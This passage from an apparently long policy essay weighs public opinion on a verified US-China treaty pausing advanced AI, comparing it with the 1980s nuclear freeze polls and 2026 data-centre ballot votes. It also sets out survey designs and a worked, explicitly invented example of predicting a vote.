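Researchers could test both accounts with a single proposed agreement. Everyone would read about the verified treaty described earlier, a five-year limit on more powerful AI with inspections in both countries. The researchers would randomly vary three other details:

- **Who signs:** an unnamed president, President Trump or a Democratic president.
- **Who endorses it:** nobody, scientists with no party, Republican senators or Democratic senators.
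- **What other people think:** no information, most Americans in favour or most Americans against.

Respondents would say whether they supported the agreement and rate, from 0 to 100, how likely China was to comply. The rating would test the explanation for the hawk's advantage. If Trump's signature raised support because people took it as a sign that the deal was safe, they should also expect more compliance. If only support rose, they were probably following their party. The researchers should measure fear of AI and hawkishness a week earlier.

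Suppose that the results for the first detail were as follows, with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The figures are invented.

| Who signs | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed president | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Trump | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| Democratic president | 70% | 30% | 50% |

If a Democrat signed the agreement, overall support would stay the same, but the gap between the parties would double from 20 points to 40. A president who relied on the overall figure would miss how easily a Republican successor could abandon the agreement.

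About 6,280 people would be enough to detect five-point differences between any two signers or any two endorsements. Trump's name brings to mind much more than his views on China, so a second version should use invented presidents and vary their party and hawkishness separately. Some people would then read about a hawkish Democrat and others about a dovish Republican.

To test whether politicians fear voters, researchers would have to survey politicians. As in the Knesset study, some would read that 75% of their voters wanted the agreement and others that 75% opposed it. Half of each group would also read that hardly any voters considered the issue important. If public opinion changed politicians' answers only when voters seemed to care, low salience would be a good explanation for what happened in 2026. Members of Congress are too few and too busy for such a study, but researchers could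 survey the more than 7,000 state legislators in the United States, who also have to win elections, although they don't vote on treaties.

### Opinion and policy in China

Hawks may have no advantage in a country without competitive elections. A leader whom voters can't remove has less need to convince them, so Goldfien expects doves to have more freedom to make peace there. Powerful insiders may still remove such a leader, but they usually know enough about foreign affairs to judge a deal for themselves. His examples are Mikhail Gorbachev, who dealt with Ronald Reagan, and Egypt's Anwar Sadat, who dealt with Israel's hawkish prime minister Menachem Begin. Both cases ended in better relations, so they can't show how often doves in such countries fail, and neither concerns China. If the argument applies to China, President Xi's own view of AI matters more than his public's, and China's conduct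 is better evidence than Chinese polls.

Public opinion could still limit what Xi can do. In late 2022 the Chinese government dropped most of its Covid restrictions soon after large protests against lockdowns, although the virus was also spreading fast and the economy was suffering. An AI agreement is unlikely to set off large protests, but if it let American inspectors into Chinese data centres, Xi's rivals within the Communist Party could use public anger against him.

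It is hard to tell whether the Chinese government is following opinion or creating it. CISS's experiment showed that news reports can change how Chinese people rate the United States. Suppose leaders privately decide in January to seek an AI agreement, and state media begin to praise cooperation in February. A poll in March finds that support has risen from 40% to 55%, and the two countries sign in April. Someone who saw only the poll and the signing would conclude that the leaders had followed the public.

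The government could also encourage opposition to use it as leverage in negotiations. Negotiators can sometimes get better terms by pointing to resistance at home, an idea political scientists call the Schelling conjecture. A Chinese negotiator might say that the public would never accept foreign inspectors while state media was urging people to reject them.

To separate these possibilities, researchers need to know when the news coverage changed and what people thought before it did. They could then compare people who follow state media closely with people who rarely do. If support rose mainly among the first group, the government probably caused the increase. Researchers could also check which posts censors deleted. If censors deleted posts in favour of inspections and left up posts against them, the government would be helping to create the opposition that its negotiators described as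 a constraint.

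## Comparing with the nuclear freeze polls of the early 1980s

About three-quarters of Americans supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. President Reagan opposed a freeze and never agreed to one, and he won 49 of the 50 states in 1984. The freeze polls are a useful comparison for AI polls because pollsters asked about conditions that AI polls have mostly left out. Support fell to 22% for a freeze by the United States alone, and to 30% for one that would give the Soviet Union an advantage.

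Scholars still disagree about how much the freeze movement contributed to the arms treaty that Reagan signed with the Soviet Union in 1987.

### What the freeze proposed

Randall Forsberg, who directed a disarmament research institute in Massachusetts, wanted a mutual and verifiable freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft designed to carry them. Both countries could keep and repair their existing weapons until later talks reduced them. Forsberg first presented her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" in 1979 at a meeting of a pacifist and environmentalist organisation, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*.

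*The Nuclear Freeze*, from the National Academies, reports that a private donor paid for the first campaign in 1980, and that voters in western Massachusetts approved a freeze referendum that November. In March 1981 peace groups from around the country made the freeze their common goal, and within two years every state had an active campaign. The movement grew partly because the proposal was simply worded, and partly because Reagan's officials had talked about fighting and surviving a nuclear war and were slow to begin arms talks.

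The simple wording also let people support the freeze for different reasons. Some arms control experts doubted that anyone could negotiate it but endorsed it to put pressure on Reagan. A poll that asked only about "a freeze" could have counted even Reagan as a supporter, because he backed a rival resolution that called for both countries to cut their forces to equal levels and then freeze them. He argued that the Soviet Union was ahead and that freezing first would lock in its lead.

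### How support changed with the conditions

In April 1982 an AP/NBC poll found 74% in favour of a verifiable US-Soviet freeze and 18% against. The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage* reports similar support in a New York Times/CBS poll, which also asked about a freeze that favoured the Soviets. In May 1983 Gallup interviewed 1,540 adults in person. Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports that Gallup asked about an agreement between the two countries for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons".

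| Poll | Condition | Support |
|---|---|---|
| AP/NBC, April 1982 | Both countries freeze, with verification | 74% |
| New York Times/CBS, 1982 | Both countries freeze at present levels | 72% |
| New York Times/CBS, 1982 | The freeze would give the Soviets an advantage | 30% |
| Gallup, May 1983 | Both countries freeze, with verification | About 72% |
| Gallup, May 1983 | The United States freezes alone | 22% |

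The 72% for Gallup combines the article's separate figures for evangelicals (60%), who made up 17% of the sample, and everyone else (75%).

The same people answered both Gallup questions, so at least half of Americans (72% − 22%) supported a mutual freeze but not a unilateral one. That made conditional restraint the most common position on nuclear weapons.

In the New York Times/CBS poll, support for the freeze fell 42 points when the question mentioned a Soviet advantage, so well over half of its supporters abandoned it. This is odd, because many Americans already thought the Soviets were ahead, according to *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986), a review of more than 50 studies. A freeze at present levels would have preserved any lead the Soviets had. Many people probably hadn't made that connection until they heard the question, as Zaller and Feldman's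 account of survey answers would predict.

None of the freeze polls found so far reports how many people would have supported a freeze if the Soviets could cheat without being caught. The closest evidence comes from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a television discussion in which Gallup's president, Andrew Kohut, said that 60% of Americans didn't trust the Soviets to keep their side of the bargain.

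Gallup's 1983 poll also found that about 76% doubted the Soviets would allow on-site inspection of their weapons. So at least 48% of Americans (72% + 76% − 100%) favoured a verifiable freeze but doubted the Soviets would accept the inspections. Jim Bell, a consultant who analysed the poll, thought that people treated the freeze question as hypothetical. People who tell pollsters today that they support an AI treaty with inspections may likewise doubt that there will ever be one.

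The public that backed the freeze wasn't especially dovish. The survey researcher Tom W. Smith reports in *The Polls* that Americans tended to think President Carter had been too soft on the Soviets, and at first liked Reagan's harder line much better. In 1984 the pollster Daniel Yankelovich and John Doble concluded in *Public mood* that most Americans opposed communism but thought their country could neither win nor survive a nuclear war, and that the public was ready for more far-reaching arms agreements. High fear combined with a strong sense of rivalry seems to have produced support for conditional restraint on nuclear weapons, and it should do the same on AI.

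Americans remained wary of the Soviet Union even after Reagan had signed a treaty with it. The Los Angeles Times article *Shift Found in American View of Soviets* describes a 1988 study in which Yankelovich found that Americans did not want "instant detente". A country can evidently reach an agreement with a rival before its public trusts that rival.

### Wide support, little worry

Fiske cites 77% support for a mutual freeze, with few differences by sex, age, income or education. People also had strong personal reasons to care. On average, respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three, and those in Chicago put it at one in two. Nationally, about 70% rated their own chances of surviving such a war as poor.

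Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war. In a January 1985 poll of 1,847 adults reported by the Los Angeles Times (1985), seven in ten said they seldom or hardly ever worried about it. Most people told pollsters that they supported a freeze but didn't write to their representatives, sign petitions or join campaign groups, and Fiske found no evidence that they expected such actions to make a difference. The voters in 2026 who expected AI to end humanity but didn't name it as a top issue were behaving much as Americans had 40 years earlier.

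Estimates of how much the freeze influenced voters differed widely. Kohut cited a Newsweek poll in which 61% said they would be more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a verifiable freeze. John Isaacs, whose campaign group was trying to unseat such candidates, guessed that only 2–5% would vote on the issue. Isaacs's figure is more believable because he had good reason to exaggerate the freeze's influence. Kohut himself said that the economy far overshadowed the freeze nationally.

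In California's 1982 Senate race, Jerry Brown supported the freeze and ran an advertisement in which a child said, "I want to go on living." Pete Wilson opposed the freeze. Californians elected Wilson on the same day they approved a freeze measure.

### From the ballot to Congress

About 30% of American voters could vote on a freeze measure in 1982, according to Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. *Nuclear Freeze* (Lowenthal and Freedman, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that the freeze won on 25 of 28 state and local ballots that November.

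These victories are weaker evidence than they look. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) argues that voters used the measures to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. Heritage opposed the freeze, but the ballot wordings support its point. California's measure only required the governor to write to the president and other officials, and the freeze it proposed was one that both sides could check. New Jersey's also called for spending the savings on "human needs and tax reduction", so a person could vote yes because of the tax cut. Heritage adds that few organisations campaigned against the measures in the states.

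Congress was more divided than the voters. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. In August the House voted 204 to 202 to replace a similar resolution with Reagan's preferred version, which called for a freeze after reductions. Freeze supporters claimed that they gained 20 to 30 seats in November's elections. That would be close to the Democrats' entire gain, and a deep recession was also hurting Republicans that year.

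In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would have ended the freeze if reductions didn't follow within a set time. The Senate voted 58 to 40 that October to set aside Kennedy's version. Neither resolution would have forced Reagan to act.

In December 1983 the campaign decided to make a more demanding request, that Congress cut off money for testing nuclear warheads and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles, provided that the Soviets stopped too. Members who had voted for both the 1983 resolution and the new MX missile could no longer support both the freeze and the missile, and according to the National Academies, the freeze lost supporters in Congress as a result.

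The Democrats still adopted a version of the freeze for the 1984 election. Their platform promised to stop several kinds of weapons tests and deployments "so long as the Soviets do the same", which is conditional restraint. Their candidate, Walter Mondale, lost heavily, but the economy had recovered and Reagan was by then offering talks himself, so the result doesn't show that voters had rejected arms control.

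### Whether the movement changed Reagan's policy

The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, the historian Lawrence Wittner and the sociologist David Meyer credit the freeze movement with pushing Reagan towards arms control, although Meyer also stresses how politicians absorbed and diluted it. Other scholars credit changes in the Soviet Union, the American military build-up or Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons.

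The best evidence for the freeze movement's influence comes from early 1982. On March 31 Reagan invited the Soviets to join him in reducing nuclear weapons. According to TIME's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control*, he did so partly to defuse public support for an immediate freeze. That spring the White House also set up a group from several departments to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion. The New Leader's *Nuclear Arms Control*, published that year, predicted that public pressure could force the administration into talks on long-range weapons before it was ready, as protests in Europe had already done with talks on shorter-range ones. The long-range talks opened in June.

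This shows that officials were worried about the movement, but not that it changed what they would accept. The administration could open talks without conceding much, and it had been preparing a position anyway. Lowenthal and Freedman suggest that its slowness left a gap which the movement filled, so the delay and the movement may each have helped cause the other. The White House group aimed to change public opinion, as governments do when they hope to keep a policy.

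The freeze movement's influence on the MX missile vote is also disputed. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credit the movement with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to pay for immediate production. They say no modern president had previously lost such a vote on a major weapon. But in March a Senate subcommittee had already voted 9 to 0 against paying for production, because the administration hadn't decided where to put the missiles. Many members therefore had a reason to vote no that was unrelated to a freeze.

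Changes in the Soviet Union best explain when an agreement came. Support for a freeze was already above 70% in 1982, so public opinion alone can't explain why Reagan signed a treaty in 1987 rather than in 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985 and accepted inspections and unequal cuts that earlier Soviet leaders had resisted. Public support may still have mattered, since it made a treaty politically safe for Reagan to sign once Gorbachev was ready.

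Supporters of the build-up can point to the treaty's terms, which it may have shaped. The treaty eliminated both countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Soviets had about 600 such missiles that could reach America's allies, and the United States had nothing comparable. A freeze would have stopped the American deployment that began in late 1983, leaving Reagan without the missiles he later traded away. But the Soviets responded to that deployment by walking out of the talks, and agreement took four more years.

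Reagan's own beliefs are the hardest explanation to test. He gave a conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev took power, which is evidence against attributing everything to Soviet change. But 1984 was an election year, so public pressure could explain the speech as well as his own beliefs could. The freeze movement probably affected the timing and tone of the early talks more than the terms of the 1987 treaty.

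### Where AI differs

| | Nuclear freeze | Limits on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors would look for | Missiles, bombers, weapons factories | Banned training inside data centres with many lawful uses |
| Who owns the technology | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| What people fear | Someone using weapons that exist | Losing control of systems that don't exist yet |
| Effect on money | Saves public money | Costs companies and their investors |

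Verification was already difficult for nuclear weapons. Lowenthal and Freedman explain that satellites and other remote methods could monitor deployment and full missile tests fairly well, but that production was much harder to track. Freeze supporters replied that a total halt would be easier to check than a partial one, because any sign of production would suggest a violation. That argument mostly fails for AI, because data centres would keep running existing systems for customers during a freeze, so activity at a data centre would not prove a violation. The nearest nuclear parallel is aircraft that could carry either nuclear or ordinary bombs, and negotiators never found an easy way to handle those.

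Cheating would also matter more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear freeze. Each superpower had about 20,000 to 30,000 warheads, so freeze supporters could argue that a few secret ones would make no military difference. But a single secret AI system might be decisive if it were far ahead of everything else. Americans wanted the freeze verified even though small violations would probably have done little harm, so they have at least as much reason to want verification for AI.

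Private ownership of AI changes who resists limits on it. A nuclear freeze would have cancelled government contracts, while limits on AI would restrict products that companies sell to the public. Technology billionaires lobbied against even Trump's mild testing order, though the largest AI laboratories have since endorsed slowing down together.

The freeze campaign could also promise voters savings. Lowenthal and Freedman estimate that a freeze would have affected at least $14.5 billion of the $23.1 billion requested for strategic forces in 1983. Campaigners for AI limits have no comparable savings to promise, though they may appeal to people who dislike data centres or fear for their jobs.

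The case for limiting AI is stronger in one respect, because stopping development early enough could prevent the system people fear from ever existing. A nuclear freeze would have left both countries able to destroy each other, as its critics pointed out. The fear of nuclear war overlapped a little with the fear of losing control of AI, since one freeze advertisement warned that "computers alone could trigger a nuclear war". Most people rarely worried about nuclear war even though they knew what had happened at Hiroshima. AI has had no comparable disaster, so fear of losing control of it is unlikely to become a leading election issue by itself.

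### What carries over

Who is ahead matters for an AI freeze as it did for a nuclear freeze. In 1964 the United States proposed a partial nuclear freeze, and the Soviet Union rejected it because it would have kept the Soviets behind. In 1983, when the Soviets claimed to be level, they proposed a comprehensive freeze at the United Nations. China may see an AI freeze today much as the Soviets saw the 1964 offer, because American officials say China is well behind. But many Americans think China is ahead, so people in both countries could reject the same freeze, each believing it would lock in the other's lead.

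The 72 percent support for a nuclear freeze is a poor guide to how many Americans would support a mutual limit on AI, because nuclear weapons were familiar and had few uses that anyone would miss. The size of the drops in support is more informative, but still only rough evidence. The 50-point gap between support for a mutual and a unilateral nuclear freeze might be smaller for AI, since about two-thirds of Americans support a pause on advanced AI when the question doesn't mention other countries. The gap might also be just as large once respondents are told that China would carry on.

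Leaders had limited influence on opinion about the freeze, and the same may be true of AI. Reagan said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating the freeze movement. In a TIME poll in December 1982, 39% of registered voters agreed that foreign Communists had "duped" the movement's leaders, and the share who saw it as a genuine grass-roots movement had fallen from 38% to 32% since June. Yet support for the freeze was about as high in May 1983 as it had been a year earlier. People also heard from leaders other than Reagan. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* (1983), which interviewed 341 prominent Americans as well as the public, found that elite opinion on arms control was closer to the public's than to the administration's. Opponents of AI limits could similarly accuse campaigners of helping China, and the freeze polls suggest that this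 would hurt the campaigners' reputation more than support for their proposal.

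## Predicting support for mutual restraint from present attitudes

Researchers could use Americans' current attitudes toward an AI treaty to predict what they will tell pollsters next year, how they would vote, and whether their government will sign an agreement and keep it. These attitudes predict future poll answers best and government action worst. Polls on policy issues usually show which side will get more votes, but large majorities in polls tend to shrink at the ballot box. In an extreme case from Nevada, support fell from 86% in polls to 50% in the vote.

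### Polls, votes and government decisions

A future poll is the easiest outcome to predict because, like today's poll, it measures opinions that people can express without giving anything up. If the wording stays the same and nothing dramatic happens, overall support should stay about the same, even if many people change their answers.

In a real vote, people know that the result may take effect. They read legal wording, hear from opponents, and can choose not to vote. The United States doesn't hold national referendums, so a vote on an AI treaty would have to be an advisory state or local measure, like those on the nuclear freeze, or an ordinary election in which the treaty was one issue among many. An ordinary election would be weaker evidence of support for the treaty, because so few people choose a candidate based on AI policy.

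A government's decision depends on a few people, and mutual restraint needs two governments. An American president has to want the agreement, China has to accept it, the Senate has to approve it if it's a treaty, and later leaders have to keep it. American opinion may influence the president and the Senate, but it has little influence on the Chinese government.

### How well issue polls predict votes

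The best evidence comes from state ballot measures. The data scientist Jonathan Robinson and two political scientists matched about 200 measures with estimates of state opinion on the same subjects. Most states had no poll of their own on most subjects, so the researchers adjusted national polls to fit each state's population. Robinson told Grossmann (2022), in the interview *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*, that the correlation between polled opinion and votes was between 0.6 and 0.7, which means polled opinion accounts for 36–49% of the variation in votes. About 90% of the measures had majority support in the polls, and that share of variation might be higher if unpopular ideas reached the ballot more often.

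Morris (2021) explains in *Yes, you can generally trust issue polling* that the most popular proposals lost the most support, and that the errors didn't favour liberals or conservatives overall. This happened to both background checks on gun buyers, a liberal cause, and parental consent for abortion, a conservative one.

| Ballot measure | Support in polls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, background checks for private gun sales, 2016 | 86% | 50.4% in favour |
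| Maine, background checks for private gun sales, 2016 | 80–90% nationally | 48.9% in favour (early count) |
| Washington State, labels on genetically modified food | 89–95% | Defeated |
| Ohio, abortion rights, 2023 | 58% | 57% in favour |

The Maine result comes from Bangor Daily News' *U.S. voters deliver mixed results on gun control measures* (2016), and the Ohio figures come from The Fulcrum, which argues that polls have consistently matched ballot results. The Ohio poll asked about the actual measure a month before the vote, while the 86% in Nevada supported background checks in general. That probably explains much of the difference in accuracy, but it can't explain all of it, because The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun-control initiatives pass in West Coast states. Why not in Maine?* reports that Nevada's measure also passed by far less than pre-election polls had predicted.

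The Arkansas Poll reports that it called six of 45 statewide elections wrong. It was more likely to miss when few people were paying attention to a ballot item or when the campaign strayed from the ballot title. Both problems could easily arise with an AI treaty.

### Why support falls

Ballot wording is one reason. Nevada's ballot asked whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes" and mentioned background checks only at the end of a long legal sentence. Mark Mellman, a Democratic pollster who worked for the measure's supporters, says in *Polls vs. initiative results* that support for one measure varied by 25 points between versions drafted by lawyers. Public polls on food labels also found only 45–66% support when they used wording like the ballot's. He concludes that ballot results are often a poor measure of what people think. As a pollster he has an interest in saying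 so, but he may well be right. Someone trying to predict a vote still has to predict how people will respond to the legal text.

Voters also tend to prefer things as they are. Robinson, Warshaw and Sides (2023) tested this in *Why Do Ballot Measure Outcomes Differ From Issue Polling Estimates?* by asking some people whether they supported a government-run healthcare system and others whether they supported "changing from the current system" to a government-run one. Across several issues, they concluded that this preference probably explains some, but not all, of the gap between polls and votes. They also found that the wording didn't always have the expected effect. Robinson told Grossmann that the people swayed by the wording were mostly unsure or only weakly in favour.

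Early polls also come before anyone has campaigned against a measure. CalMatters' *Do Californians really cool on ballot measures as the election approaches?* (2019) found that net support for California ballot measures, the share in favour minus the share against, fell by an average of 7 points a month, equivalent to 3.5% of voters switching from support to opposition. Support fell for 71% of the measures and rose for the rest.

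Supporters may not be able to win these people back by arguing harder. *Ballot Initiatives and Status Quo Bias* (Dyck and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2018) found in two survey experiments that arguments against a measure increased "no" votes, while arguments for it didn't increase "yes" votes. The paper acknowledges that other recent research finds campaign spending effective on both sides. In Nevada, opponents argued that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would become a crime. The measure exempted such loans, but Mellman says the attack still moved votes. Opponents of an AI treaty would have an easier job, since they could truthfully say that foreign inspectors would enter American data centres.

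Party leaders' positions also affect support. Republican leaders opposed the Nevada measure, and Mellman had warned his clients that they would be in trouble if gun owners and Republicans, together more than half the electorate, treated the vote as a question of identity. *Decision shapers* compared places where a supporter of a proposal had narrowly won office with places where an opponent had. Having a supporter in office raised the "yes" vote by about 8.7 points. The effect was largest where voters had little other information, and most voters would have little information about AI verification.

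### The data centre votes of November 2026

Local votes on data centres in 2026 went largely as polls suggested. On November 3, voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local measures (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They approved 27 measures against data centres, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of large developments. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, an October poll found that 71% of Ohioans wanted a temporary ban on new data centres (cited in Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*).

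A general preference for voting "no" can't explain these results, because 27 of the 28 restrictive measures passed. But a ban on data centres changes the law to keep a town the way it is. People who dislike change could vote for a ban but might vote against a treaty that brought in new inspectors and rules.

It isn't clear how many of these voters were worried about AI itself. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71% opposed to a local AI data centre in March 2026. When Gallup asked opponents in April for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about one in five mentioned local quality of life. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI. Tom's Hardware's *'America hates data centers'* describes 10,202 comments made at local government meetings in 2026. More than 90% were negative, but only 21% mentioned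 AI.

Masley accepts the reasons people give and argues that the backlash is about data centres, not AI safety or jobs. *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that the physical effects can't be the main reason, because people would rather live near a coal plant and hardly change their minds when told about the economic benefits. Gallup's figures give this some support, since only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant. People at a council meeting may also talk about water even if AI worries them more, because the council can do something about water. But a hidden motive could be something other than fear of AI, such as dislike of technology companies.

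The results would be weak evidence about support for a treaty even if all these voters feared AI. A town that bans a data centre doesn't give up America's lead, because the company can build somewhere else. Voters didn't have to decide whether to trust China, or whether to keep a limit while China was suspected of cheating. The measures probably also reached the ballot mostly where a project had already angered people. The votes do show that people will act on an AI-related issue when its effects are local.

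### A procedure for making a prediction

A pollster who wants to predict a vote on an AI treaty could proceed as follows:

1. **Ask about the real terms.** The question should name China and spell out the terms, as the verified-treaty version described earlier does. If a treaty or ballot measure already exists, the question should use its wording.
2. **Separate firm answers from unstable ones.** Interview the same people again a month or two later, and allow for those who repeat an answer by luck.
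3. **Allow for an opposing campaign.** Show a random half of the sample the strongest arguments on both sides, and see how people without firm views divide.
4. **Allow for party leaders.** Estimate support with each party's leaders in favour and against.
5. **Give a range.** Vary each assumption separately, and report which one matters most.

In the second step, the pollster shouldn't simply delete the unstable answers, because people without firm views can still vote and may decide the result.

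### A worked example

All the inputs here are invented. In the earlier example, 590 of 1,000 people supported a verified treaty. Suppose 260 opposed it and 150 weren't sure. A campaigner would quote the 69% support among those who took a side rather than the 59% among everyone.

A month later, 478 people support the treaty for a second time, but the pollster estimates that 98 of them had no firm view and gave the same answer by luck. That leaves 380 firm supporters. The same calculation gives 170 firm opponents, so the other 450 people are unsettled. If everyone votes and firm supporters don't change their minds, then

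share voting yes = F + (U × y) + L

Here F is the share of firm supporters, U is the unsettled share, y is the proportion of unsettled people who vote yes, and L is the effect of party leaders in points. The unsettled people who took a side in the first interview favoured the treaty by 70% to 30%. The pollster expects an opposing campaign to reduce that to 40%, and expects party leaders to cancel each other out. The prediction is

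38% + (45% × 0.4) + 0 = 56%

This is 13 points below the campaigner's figure, or just under four months of the average decline in California. The pollster then varies one assumption at a time, using ranges she thinks have a 90% chance of including the true value.

| Assumption | Range | Share voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsettled people who vote yes | 20% to 60% | 47% to 65% |
| Effect of party leaders | −4 to +4 points | 52% to 60% |
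| Firm supporters | 32% to 44% | 52% to 60% |

How unsettled people respond to the campaign matters most, with a range more than twice as wide as either of the others. If the three errors are unrelated, the pollster can combine them by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root:

√(9² + 4² + 3.6²) ≈ 10.5 points

The prediction therefore ranges from about 46% to 66%, which includes both defeat and a comfortable win. If she knew for certain that 40% of unsettled people would vote in favor, as she expected, the range would shrink to 51–61%. Testing the campaign arguments is therefore a better use of her money than asking another 1,000 people the original question.

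The range may still be too narrow. A fall as large as Nevada's would leave the treaty with only 34%, less than its firm support. This could happen only if some people who had given the same answer twice changed their minds, and the formula assumes they won't. The pollster should report 34% as a bad case, even if she considers it unlikely, because a fall of that size has happened before.

Predicting whether the two governments will reach an agreement requires different inputs from predicting public support. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an American president proposes a treaty, a 40% chance that China then accepts, a 50% chance that the Senate approves it, and a 60% chance that both countries keep it for five years. The chance of all four is 3.6%. If strong public support raised the chance of Senate approval to 80%, the total would still be only 5.8%. Public support could also make a president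 more willing to propose the treaty, but even if a proposal were certain, the total would rise only to 19%.

### Events that could change the prediction

A prediction based on today's attitudes assumes that nothing happens to change them. Four kinds of event could do so.

| Event | Likely effect on support for mutual limits |
|---|---|
| An AI disaster | Higher if people blame AI in general; possibly lower if they blame China |
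| A Chinese breakthrough | Lower among people who want to catch up; higher among those who now see more to gain from China stopping |
| Exposed cheating by China | Lower, mostly among conditional restrainers |
| A signed agreement | Higher in the signing president's party; possibly lower in the other |

How long such changes last depends on the event. In Gallup's polls, 43% of Americans wanted stricter gun laws in October 2011. The figure was 58% in December 2012, days after a gunman killed 20 children at Sandy Hook Elementary School, and 49% the following October. About 60% of the increase had disappeared within ten months. If an AI disaster raised support for a treaty by 15 points and the effect faded at the same rate, less than 2 points would remain after two years, and arms treaties often take longer than that to negotiate.

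Opinion of China, by contrast, stayed lower for decades after the Tiananmen Square massacre. Gallup found that 72% of Americans viewed China favourably in early 1989 and 34% did that August. Over the next three decades, no Gallup poll put the figure above 53%. The massacre can't explain the whole decline, because later disputes over trade and security helped keep the figure down.

The difference may have arisen because Sandy Hook drew attention to a danger people already knew about, while Tiananmen changed what they thought of China's government. If the same is true of AI, alarm after an accident would fade faster than distrust after China was caught cheating. Two cases are too few to establish this, and neither involved an agreement that both countries wanted to save. After any of these events, pollsters should interview the same people within a few weeks and again a year later before treating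 the first result as a lasting change.
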